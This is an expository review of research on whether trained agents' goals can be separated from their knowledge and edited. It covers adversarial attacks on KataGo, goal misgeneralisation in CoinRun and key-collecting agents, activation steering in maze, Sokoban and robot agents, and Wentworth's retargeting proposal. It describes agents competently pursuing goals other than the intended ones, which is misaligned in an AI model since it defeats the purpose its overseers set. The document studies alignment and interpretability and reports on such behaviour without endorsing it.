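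With the repairs in the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games with 256 visits. But each new adversary changed details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A human would see these as the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. The network had learned to handle particular kinds of ring, but this did not carry over reliably to the next kind.

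The latest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and by 2026 it also supported transformer networks, but the result above gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone would remove the weakness.

In all these repairs, the developers kept the goal the same and tried to correct only what the network knew. This is much easier when the knowledge is in a separate component. KataGo once had trouble with ladders too, until hand-written code began working them out and giving the network the answer as an input. An earlier adversary had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Nobody has similarly short code to determine whether a large ring will survive, so the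 developers had to teach the network by example.

### Wrong about the stones or about the winner?

If one part of KataGo worked out which groups will survive and another used the answer to estimate who will win, either part could cause the mistake. KataGo's ownership output, which predicts who will end up with each point, offers a way to tell which part caused it.

Suppose KataGo's ring cannot be saved. If only the second part were at fault, the ownership output would correctly assign the ring's points to the opponent, but the win prediction would still favour KataGo. If the first part were at fault, the ownership output would wrongly assign those points to KataGo, making the win prediction too high.

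A network without separate parts could also get both outputs wrong, if one faulty pattern in the trunk fed both heads. Comparing the outputs could reveal a bad judgement based on correct facts, but it could not show whether a fault was in a separate component or in a shared trunk. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report ownership predictions for ring positions alongside the win predictions, so their papers don't provide even this comparison.

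The indirect evidence suggests that KataGo misjudged which stones would survive. On the paired boards, the same groups were alive or dead whether the ring was closed or broken. An evaluator given a correct list of survivors would have rated the two boards almost equally, but KataGo did not.

KataGo also overrates its opponent's rings as well as its own. In the forum discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player describes KataGo starting a complicated fight, or playing elsewhere, when it could have killed the adversary's ring. Another post compares this to ladders, where a network that hasn't learned the concept sometimes starts a chase that fails and sometimes runs from one it can't escape. A false belief that rings are safe fits these games better than a bias towards expecting to win, which would make KataGo overrate only its own rings.

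The policy head makes the mistake too, since KataGo doesn't defend the ring. In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's value head usually recognised the right move once it was given the resulting position. KataGo's search gives its value head a great many later positions, but the estimates often stay wrong until the capture is very close.

A shared mistake in the trunk would explain why both heads fail. The trunk plausibly holds information about survival, because Wu found a pattern resembling predicted ownership inside an earlier Go network that had been trained only to predict human moves. The unusual channels in layer 26 are also in KataGo's trunk, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. But Wang and colleagues only observed these channels. A test like Du's would copy their activations from the board with the broken ring to the board with the closed ring and record the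 policy, win and ownership outputs. If all three improved, the same error would be affecting all of them.

KataGo loses these games while predicting that it will win them, so the losses also don't suggest that it has a goal other than winning, such as making large rings.

Another attack comes closer to a case where the network has the facts right but judges the position wrongly. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones and then need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 512 visits per move.

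KataGo's network receives the repetition rule as input, along with a marker for any move that the rule currently forbids. Yet according to Wu, changing the rule in the input does not change the network's predictions in these positions, so its estimate does not take the rule into account. The network may still be making a factual mistake, by failing to work out what the rule implies for the dead group. Unlike the ring attacks, this one becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more, because the search code applies the rule exactly and the trouble appears within two or three moves.

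## Attempts to find and change the goal of a trained agent

Other researchers have tried to find whatever sets a trained agent's goal and replace it while keeping the agent's skills, the opposite of the repairs to KataGo. They have mostly used mazes and simple video games, where an agent can head for many different things and anyone watching can see which one.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

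Training sometimes accidentally produces a mismatch between skill and goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

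They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent earns little of its original reward because it competently pursues something else. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$. The right-hand sum is the path's probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for choosing actions that serves no particular goal. The weights $\eta$ give how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger on average.

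In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. For a path that got stuck when the starting point moved, that probability was 6.7%. The sums needed to calculate these probabilities are too large for a game like CoinRun, so Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal in that game by watching it play altered levels.

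In the original levels, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward, so the agent tends to learn whichever is easier. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

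An agent can also come to pursue something that used to be a means to its goal. In another of Langosco's games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

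A language model agent can also go after keys it doesn't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on moving through a grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards it. A written prompt sets this agent's goal, so changing the goal takes one sentence, but the prompt did not fully override the agent's tendency to fetch keys.

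These results show that the same skills can serve different goals, but not that the goal is a replaceable part, because an agent that runs to the right might consist entirely of reflexes for moving in that direction.

### The actor and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues tested whether they could read an agent's goal from its value estimate in CoinRun. The agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates value. They gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference.

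The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. If the actor had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back. The actor had learned to run right even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

Training levels ended at the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on the space beyond the wall. Still, anyone who took the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have mispredicted its behaviour.

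### Redirecting a maze agent with one number

Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network of one of these agents. The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained for 200 million steps in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

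Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent has to choose between the two. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An efficient planner would ignore straight-line distance, because walls can make a nearby square take many steps to reach.

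About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. In 11 of these channels, the numbers are high where the cheese is. To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers took the numbers the network computed in all 11 for one maze and copied them in while it processed another. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

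They then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer, often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they calculated

$$P(s_t)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at each of the $t$ steps on the direct path to square $s_t$. The result is a typical probability per step, which allows a fair comparison between near and distant squares.

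In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the agent's probability of staying on the path to the target at each step, averaged over all target squares, was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. These probabilities multiply over the steps of a path, so an agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it might still reach the target by a less direct route.

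The edit succeeded less often when the target square was further from the agent's usual route to the top right corner, but it made the agent more likely to reach the target at every distance. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

### A new goal or a false belief?

Several of Mini and colleagues' results favour the view that the channels record where the cheese is. If so, the edit gives the agent a false belief about its location and does not change the agent's goal. Mini and colleagues instead describe the agent's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

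The channels hold the position of the cheese even when the agent is not going there. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the agent ignored that position, much as it often ignores real cheese in such places. If the channels recorded the agent's current destination, the copied activations should have sent it there.

They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. This usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view, though the effects differed in a few mazes. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not strengthen the agent's attraction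 to cheese, as it should have if the vector represented that attraction.

A second vector made the agent more strongly attracted to the top right corner. The researchers obtained it by comparing an ordinary maze with one that had an open path further into the corner. They suspect that it raises the priority of going there. It could also make the network represent an open path that doesn't exist.

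*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a similar edit in an agent that receives its goal as an input. This agent tends to move toward places whose internal representation resembles that of the goal. The researchers left the goal input unchanged but gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal. The agent then often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal.

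The maze edit therefore passes the test of independent change in one direction, because it changes what the agent takes to be true without changing its goal. That may be enough for someone who only wants the agent to walk to a certain square. But no false information about the cheese would make the agent explore every dead end or stay as far from the cheese as possible.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

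In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on this game for 250 million steps. The agent learned to plan, even though it was given no search procedure or model of the rules.

Linear probes could decode the agent's plan from its activations. For each square, they predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes on the raw board did much worse. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one by editing its plan. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the required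 move at the start of the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so the edit had to leave the agent's other skills intact.

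In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar edits on ordinary hard levels. The edits changed a box's direction in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. They tended to fail when the new push would trap a box, and when the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

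This is how an agent should behave if it keeps recomputing its plan from a goal that the edit did not change. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another possible cause: they edited only one square at a time while the rest of the network still held the old plan. They also looked for a representation of how good each plan is and did not find one. Editing the agent's choice of which target to fill next changed its move as intended in only 4.6% of cases.

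### Plan and value in the same numbers

Taufeeque's team later found a simpler way to read the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, and doing it to the network's 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

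The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Certain weights extend each path one square at a time in the direction of its channel, so they contain the game's rule that a push to the right moves a box one square right. The channels take negative values at walls, and the same weights carry those values back along the path and erase it, which lets another path take its place. When two paths compete for a box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

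The numbers in the path channels therefore represent both a plan and its score. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function for actions. Some channels are dedicated to the targets, but the network uses a single set of numbers to combine its knowledge of how boxes move with its evaluation of where to move them.

This learned evaluation also differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, because the path channels don't give longer paths lower numbers. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path connects to the target sooner. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter.

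Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Their evidence that the network plans internally is strong, but their evidence that its goal differs from the training reward is weaker, because the network chooses the long path only when someone gives that path a head start. The network may just have a way of finding short paths that takes little computation but fails in unusual conditions.

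The researchers also changed the agent's ability without changing its goal. The network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 because its plans fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25.

None of this gives the agent a different goal. Every level it trained on had the same goal, and these studies found no setting for choosing another. Writing false targets into the channels that track the real ones would, like the maze edit, change what the agent takes to be true, not its goal.

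### Why comparing two routes can fail

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show in *Policy Gradient Steering* that steering with a difference of averages can fail even in a tiny grid where two routes lead to the same goal. Their agent took the upper route 43% of the time before steering. They subtracted its average activations on lower-route runs from those on upper-route runs and added the difference to its activations, but it then took the upper route 41% of the time.

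The agent chooses its route at the fork, where it sees the same thing in both kinds of run. Its activations $h$ there are therefore the same in both, and their difference is $h-h=0$. The activations differ only once the agent is on one route or the other, so the resulting vector represents the agent's location rather than the cause of its choice.

Poupart and colleagues instead gave a reward for the preferred route and used it to calculate the vector:

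$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b(o_t))\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big]$$

$G_t$ is the new reward collected from step $t$ onwards, and $b(o_t)$ is a baseline. The last factor is the change in activations that would make the chosen action more likely. The vector therefore shifts the agent towards actions that led to more reward than the baseline. Adding the vector raised the share of upper routes to 82%, close to the 86% achieved by retraining the weights. Removing it restores the original agent.

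They also tried this in chess, on a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1500. They made one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. On new puzzles, each vector multiplied the typical probability of the right move by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. The vectors changed which good moves the network found. The new reward was for solving puzzles, which favors much the same moves as the goal of winning, just as both routes in the grid led to the same square.

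### Looking for a goal setting in Craftax

Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, offers more goals to choose from. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each new achievement. Thomas Bush, first author of the Sokoban study above, trained a network of about 5 million weights on Craftax for a billion steps. *Searching for Goals*, his account of the project, describes two attempts to redirect the network, inspired by a proposal to "retarget the search" of an advanced agent.

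Bush first trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. They were very accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. He concludes that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly. The agent could still represent them in a way that a linear probe can't read, or represent goals that he didn't test.

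His second attempt changed the agent's weights. He made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one for killing cows only, with a heavy penalty for changing the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

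*Searching for Goals* suggests that this retraining may have strengthened the reflexes that make the agent attack a cow when it sees one, rather than replaced one goal with another. The original agent already kills cows at times, since the game rewards the first kill. If the agent had a general goal setting, changing "cow" to "coal" in one place would be enough for the rest of the network to produce the actions needed to get coal. Bush found separate sets of weights for particular goals, and no way to use them for a goal that the agent hadn't learned.

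He considers this explanation likelier but not proven, and he did not directly test whether the agent plans ahead. The number of weights is small partly because the method's penalty discouraged larger changes. The new goal also still has to be taught, since each transplant requires a copy of the agent that has already trained on the new reward for a twentieth as long as the original agent trained.

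A smaller project tried instead to train an agent whose goal would be easy to change. In a 4×4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle, the agent at first earned nearly the full reward for picking up a purple key and a tenth of it for any other. Every 250,000 steps or so, the reward switched between favouring the purple key and the blue key. Early in training, each phase was too short for the agent to learn either task well. Later, it typically ended each phase with an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95 out of 1.

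The agent must therefore keep something useful for both tasks after each switch, most likely the ability to find keys and avoid the obstacle. The researcher hoped to find the part that changes and edit it so that the agent would collect a yellow key, but had not yet tried. The experiment so far shows that brief retraining can redirect the agent, which is a weaker result than changing its goal directly.

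### Where the new goals came from

Researchers had to supply each new goal in a form the agent could already use, which was a possible cheese position in the maze and part of a route in Sokoban. Changing what an agent favoured, in the two-route grid and in Craftax, required a new reward and a calculation of how the network should change to earn more of it. Bush's work with probes was the only attempt to read a goal from an agent's activations and write in another, and it failed.

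*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to supply a robot's goal from outside its network, using steering directions learned without reference to any particular target. A person clicks on an object in the camera image, and a separate procedure keeps track of that goal while relying on the network for the skill of reaching. Each time the network chooses the robot's next movements, the procedure decides how strongly to apply each direction. In one example, the arm would have gone to a red mug but went to a white one instead.

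The new goals were also close to what the agents had already learned to do. Cheese can lie on any open square, both Sokoban routes solve the level, and killing a cow is a normal part of Craftax. None of these experiments gave an agent a goal that its training had penalised or never included, such as losing for a chess engine.

Most of the success rates also measure only whether an agent took the intended route or move, not whether it pursued its new goal as well as an agent trained for that goal from the start. Bush's comparison comes closest to measuring this, but it used a retrained copy of the agent as the standard, and the transplanted weights came from that same copy.

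Most of these agents trained on a single reward, so they had little use for a general setting that specifies the goal. The experiments are therefore better evidence about single-reward agents than about agents given a different goal for each task.

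## What this implies for redirecting general agents

If an agent's goal were a separate part, people could correct a misguided agent by replacing that part and keeping its skills. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this approach as "just retarget the search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His proposal inspired the Craftax experiments, which found no general setting for an agent's goal.

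### Pointing a search at a new target

In Wentworth's plan, researchers first find the AI's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. They then find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve goals. Finally, they rewire this process, or set its inputs, so that it works towards the chosen concept.

The plan needs very good tools for reading networks, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that training gives the AI a general-purpose search that accepts different targets. The second is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that AI systems form many of the same concepts as people do, so that a suitable concept exists in the AI. Wentworth expects researchers would probably have to express the target in the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made. They might also have to repeat the edit during training, while the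 search is still forming, so that the AI never becomes capable with the wrong goal.

If the plan worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of a trained system pursuing something other than the intended goal. The CoinRun agent did this when it ran past the coin. People would still have to choose the right target, the problem of outer alignment. Wentworth himself doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent AI, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

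*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* divides the task of redirecting an agent into finding where its goal is stored and knowing what to write there. The second step was easy in the maze and Sokoban experiments because every target was a place or a route on a grid, but nobody knows how to write "what people want" in that form.

### Does a new target need new heuristics?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's essay that powerful AI systems probably won't contain such a search. A model that can do only 10^15 calculations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the outcome depends mostly on which plans it considers. The heuristics (rules of thumb) that suggest those plans may be useful only for the old goal.

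His example is A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* explores the most promising place first, and ranks each place $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost from $n$ to the goal. If the goal moves, $g$ stays the same but $h$ is wrong. An A* search that kept the old estimate would begin by heading for the old goal, and might return a needlessly long route to the new one. According to Shah, heuristics like $h$ are very specific to their setting and goal, and would have to become more so for the search to become more powerful.

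Wentworth answers that a program can often generate $h$ automatically by *relaxing* the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. If a maze had no walls, the length of the shortest route to a target would be the straight-line distance. Walls can only make a route longer, so this distance never overestimates the real one, and A* can use it and still find the shortest route. Suppose two junctions are each two steps from the start, one at a straight-line distance of 3 from the target and the other at 6. Their scores are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 6 = 8, so A* tries the one nearer the target first. For a new target, the program puts new coordinates into the same formula. Wentworth concludes that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal.

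The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied fits this description fairly well. Straight-line distance helped predict which way it went, and editing the apparent position of the cheese sent the agent to many different squares. But the formula covers only goals of the form "reach this place", so it would be little help to an agent whose goal was to visit every dead end.

Relaxation is also less helpful in chess. The obvious constraint to drop is the opponent's freedom to reply, but those replies are most of what makes the game hard. Engines instead get their best heuristics from the results of games and searches, which depend on the goal. Another reader of Wentworth's essay points out that if someone wanted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search would carry over, but the heuristics for winning and the endgame tables would not. That goal is already met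 at the start of the game, since a player has eight pawns and can never gain another, but the argument also holds for keeping as many pawns as possible until the end, or for losing chess.

The engines therefore support Shah on evaluation and Wentworth on much of what evaluation uses. An engine for losing chess could keep the search, most of the move generator and perhaps the attention heads in Leela's network that follow how pieces move, but it would need a new evaluation. Shah's point about which plans a system considers also applies to Leela, which missed many of the forgotten puzzles in short searches because its policy ranked the right move too low.

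However, nothing in these engines' training favored heuristics that work for several goals, so they are weak evidence about an agent whose training did. The Sokoban agent is the clearest case of planning inside a trained network, but it doesn't test Wentworth's proposal either, because its environment makes retargeting infeasible, as *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* points out.

### People as an example of retargetable search

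Wentworth's best evidence for a general-purpose search is that people can work on tasks for which they have no inborn heuristics. He lists tasks that one colleague took on over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party.

Shah asked which part of such an agent one would edit, since it constantly sets itself new problems. Wentworth would change only the outermost target. The edited agent should still be free to set itself smaller problems, just as someone who has to ship books by Christmas will set themselves the problem of finding a courier. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to depend more on heuristics tuned to their training than on search.

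If only the outermost target of a search changes, its estimates can still assume the old goal, as KataGo's would if it were rewarded for owning one corner. (Turner and gwern disagreed, in discussing AlphaZero, about how far such estimates determine what a program aims at.) The search that Wentworth describes would avoid this problem by giving each subproblem its own target, provided it could also judge progress towards that target.

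People have practised many tasks, so their adaptability is not evidence that an agent trained on one task would be equally adaptable. One reader observed that people are much better at seeking status than at building large iron cubes, and argued that a retargeted AI might likewise lose to rivals that kept the goals they were trained for. Another replied that an AI could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough, if people could retarget all the AI systems that mattered.

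Shah's remaining objection is that retargeting fails without excellent interpretability tools, while other safety methods can benefit from weak ones. In debate, for example, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, one system could point out that its opponent's neurons related to making pathogens are active. The maze experiments are partial evidence against this objection. Mini and colleagues found only some of the ways the network tracks the cheese, but could still redirect the agent much of the time. Partial control is far less reassuring in an agent that could do serious harm when the edit fails.

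### Taylor's argument that beliefs and goals don't come apart

Wentworth's proposal treats an agent's goal as a part that a researcher can identify. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that minds generally have such a part. She rejects a strong form of the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents end up with the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks agents contain "oblique" parts that are neither beliefs that improve with intelligence nor values that stay the same, so agents don't tend to divide into those two categories.

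One of her arguments is that the same behaviour always fits more than one combination of beliefs and values. Suppose an agent gives each possible state of the world $w$ a probability $P(w)$, and each outcome $o$ a utility $U(o)$, a number for how good the outcome is. If action $a$ in world $w$ produces the outcome $r(a,w)$, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

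Now take any statement $e$ about the world that the agent's action can't affect, such as "it will rain today". Let $[e(w)]$ be 1 in worlds where $e$ is true and 0 elsewhere. We double the weight on the worlds where $e$ is true, divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and halve the utility of everything that happens in those worlds:

$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)\,(1+[e(w)])}{Z}, \qquad U' = \frac{U}{1+[e(w)]}$$

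The factor $1+[e(w)]$ cancels when we multiply the two:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U' = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

$Z$ is positive and the same for every action, so it does not change the ranking of actions. The derivation requires $U'$ to depend on whether $e$ was true, so an outcome has to include that information, as in "I stayed dry in the rain" rather than just "I stayed dry".

For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 25%. Doubling the weight on rain gives weights of 0.50 for rain and 0.75 for no rain. These add up to $Z = 1.25$, so the new chance of rain is $0.50/1.25 = 40\%$.

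| | Original agent | Altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 25% | 40% |
| Utility of umbrella in rain | 8 | 4 |
| Utility of umbrella when dry | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of no umbrella when dry | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility with umbrella | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Expected utility without | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Both agents leave the umbrella at home. Giving them more information won't reveal the difference. If both hear the same forecast and agree on how reliable it is, they will update their probabilities by the same factors, the extra $1+[e(w)]$ will still cancel, and they will keep making the same choice. By Taylor's argument, someone who only watches an agent cannot determine what it believes and what it values, even if the agent learns new things while they watch.

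The two agents do respond differently if a researcher sets the probability of rain to 40% in both programs. The altered agent already had that probability, so it still leaves the umbrella. The original agent now gets 6.8 with the umbrella and 6.0 without, so it takes the umbrella. As with the stone-taking programs, ambiguous behaviour is not evidence that an agent mixes knowledge and evaluation internally.

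Taylor considers this argument weaker than another, which is that agents of limited intelligence can't have the tidy probabilities and utilities used above, because calculating with them takes too much computation in a complex world. The engines support this second argument, since they have to rely on learned estimates of value. Taylor suggests that the parts of the human brain that look like values may similarly have facts learned from experience mixed in. But AlphaZero also has a few lines of code that score a finished game, and these stay separate from everything it has learned. Whether such a program divides neatly into knowledge and values depends on whether "its values" means the score or the estimates.

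Another of her arguments applies directly to retargeting. People usually define a goal in terms of certain concepts, and a more intelligent agent may replace those concepts with better ones, as physicists did when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. The old goal then has to be translated, and there may be no obviously correct translation. Wentworth acknowledges that a target may stop working if the AI handles such changes badly. We can't learn much about this from chess and Go, because a king or a stone remains the same thing however skilled the player becomes.

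### When the goal arrives as text

Language-model agents are closer than a chess engine to what Wentworth has in mind, since a user can give them a new goal by typing a sentence. They are also closer to the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem. Millidge's argument about the drawbacks of separating knowledge from evaluation is weaker when the goal keeps changing. But an agent may not fully follow a change of instructions.

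*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that answer questions by searching for documents. When a user changed the request partway through, models trained on fixed questions often looked up evidence for the new request but then answered the old one, so the change redirected only part of their behaviour. Training with such interruptions raised accuracy on changed requests from 11.1% to 31.3% in one small model and from 36.6% to 44.6% in another.

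Robots can fail in a simpler way, by doing what they are told not to do. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a network built on the language model Llama 2 that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, such as putting a bowl on the stove. OpenVLA completed 78% of the tasks it was told to do. When told not to do a task, it did that task in 79% of runs and completed no task in the rest.

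A probe on an early layer of OpenVLA detected without error whether the instruction contained "not", but a probe for the goal gave similar readings with and without that word. The network therefore encoded that the instruction was a prohibition but did not use this information to choose a task. Its training on these tasks had never included a negated instruction.

### Editing the goal inside a robot's network

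Srivastava and Aqlan also tried to change OpenVLA's goal by intervening on its internal activity. They first looked for where the model represents the goal by patching activations between runs with the same image but different instructions. They measured how far the robot's first action shifted towards the other run's task, with a score of 1 meaning a complete shift.

| Activations copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 onward |
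|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the instruction | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Last position before the action | 0.04 | – | 0.77 |

The network's early layers store information about the task with the words of the instruction. Between layers 12 and 16, most of the information that determines the first action moves to the last position of the prompt, where the network begins to generate a movement.

In tests on whole runs, adding a fixed direction to the activations for the instruction's words at layer 8 made the robot carry out the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed directions and one-off patches at layers 12 to 20 succeeded in none of 158. The network outputs each movement as a series of numbers, one at a time, and a patch at the last position of the prompt changed the first number while the later ones still depended on the original instruction. Replacing the activations for every number at layer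 24 with those computed under the other instruction redirected 15 of 18 runs.

This is the clearest success so far at editing a goal inside a network derived from a language model, because the robot completed a different task instead of just changing its next move. However, the new goal was always one of the ten tasks this copy of OpenVLA was trained on, and most test runs came from only three pairs of tasks. The edit at layer 8 also changes how the network processes the instruction, so it resembles rewriting the prompt. Wentworth's plan would have to work on an agent whose goal differs from its instructions, and this experiment doesn't show where in the network such a goal would be.

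### A direction for what the model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something more like an evaluation. They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to complete. They used these choices to calculate a score for each of several thousand tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic the probe had not seen.

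Next they steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. Varying the strength moved the probability of choosing a particular task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, although a probe could predict that model's preferences even better.

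The direction seems to represent how much the model favours an option in its current role, rather than a fixed list of what is good. When Gemma was in its usual helpful role, the probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When a prompt assigned it an evil character, the order reversed. Adding the direction during open-ended conversation made the evil character more evil, but didn't noticeably make the helpful assistant evil.

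So editing along this direction can make the model favor a given option more, but the role still determines which options it favors without the edit. The equivalent in a chess engine would be adding a bonus to one move's score. Retargeting the engine would mean changing how it scores every move.

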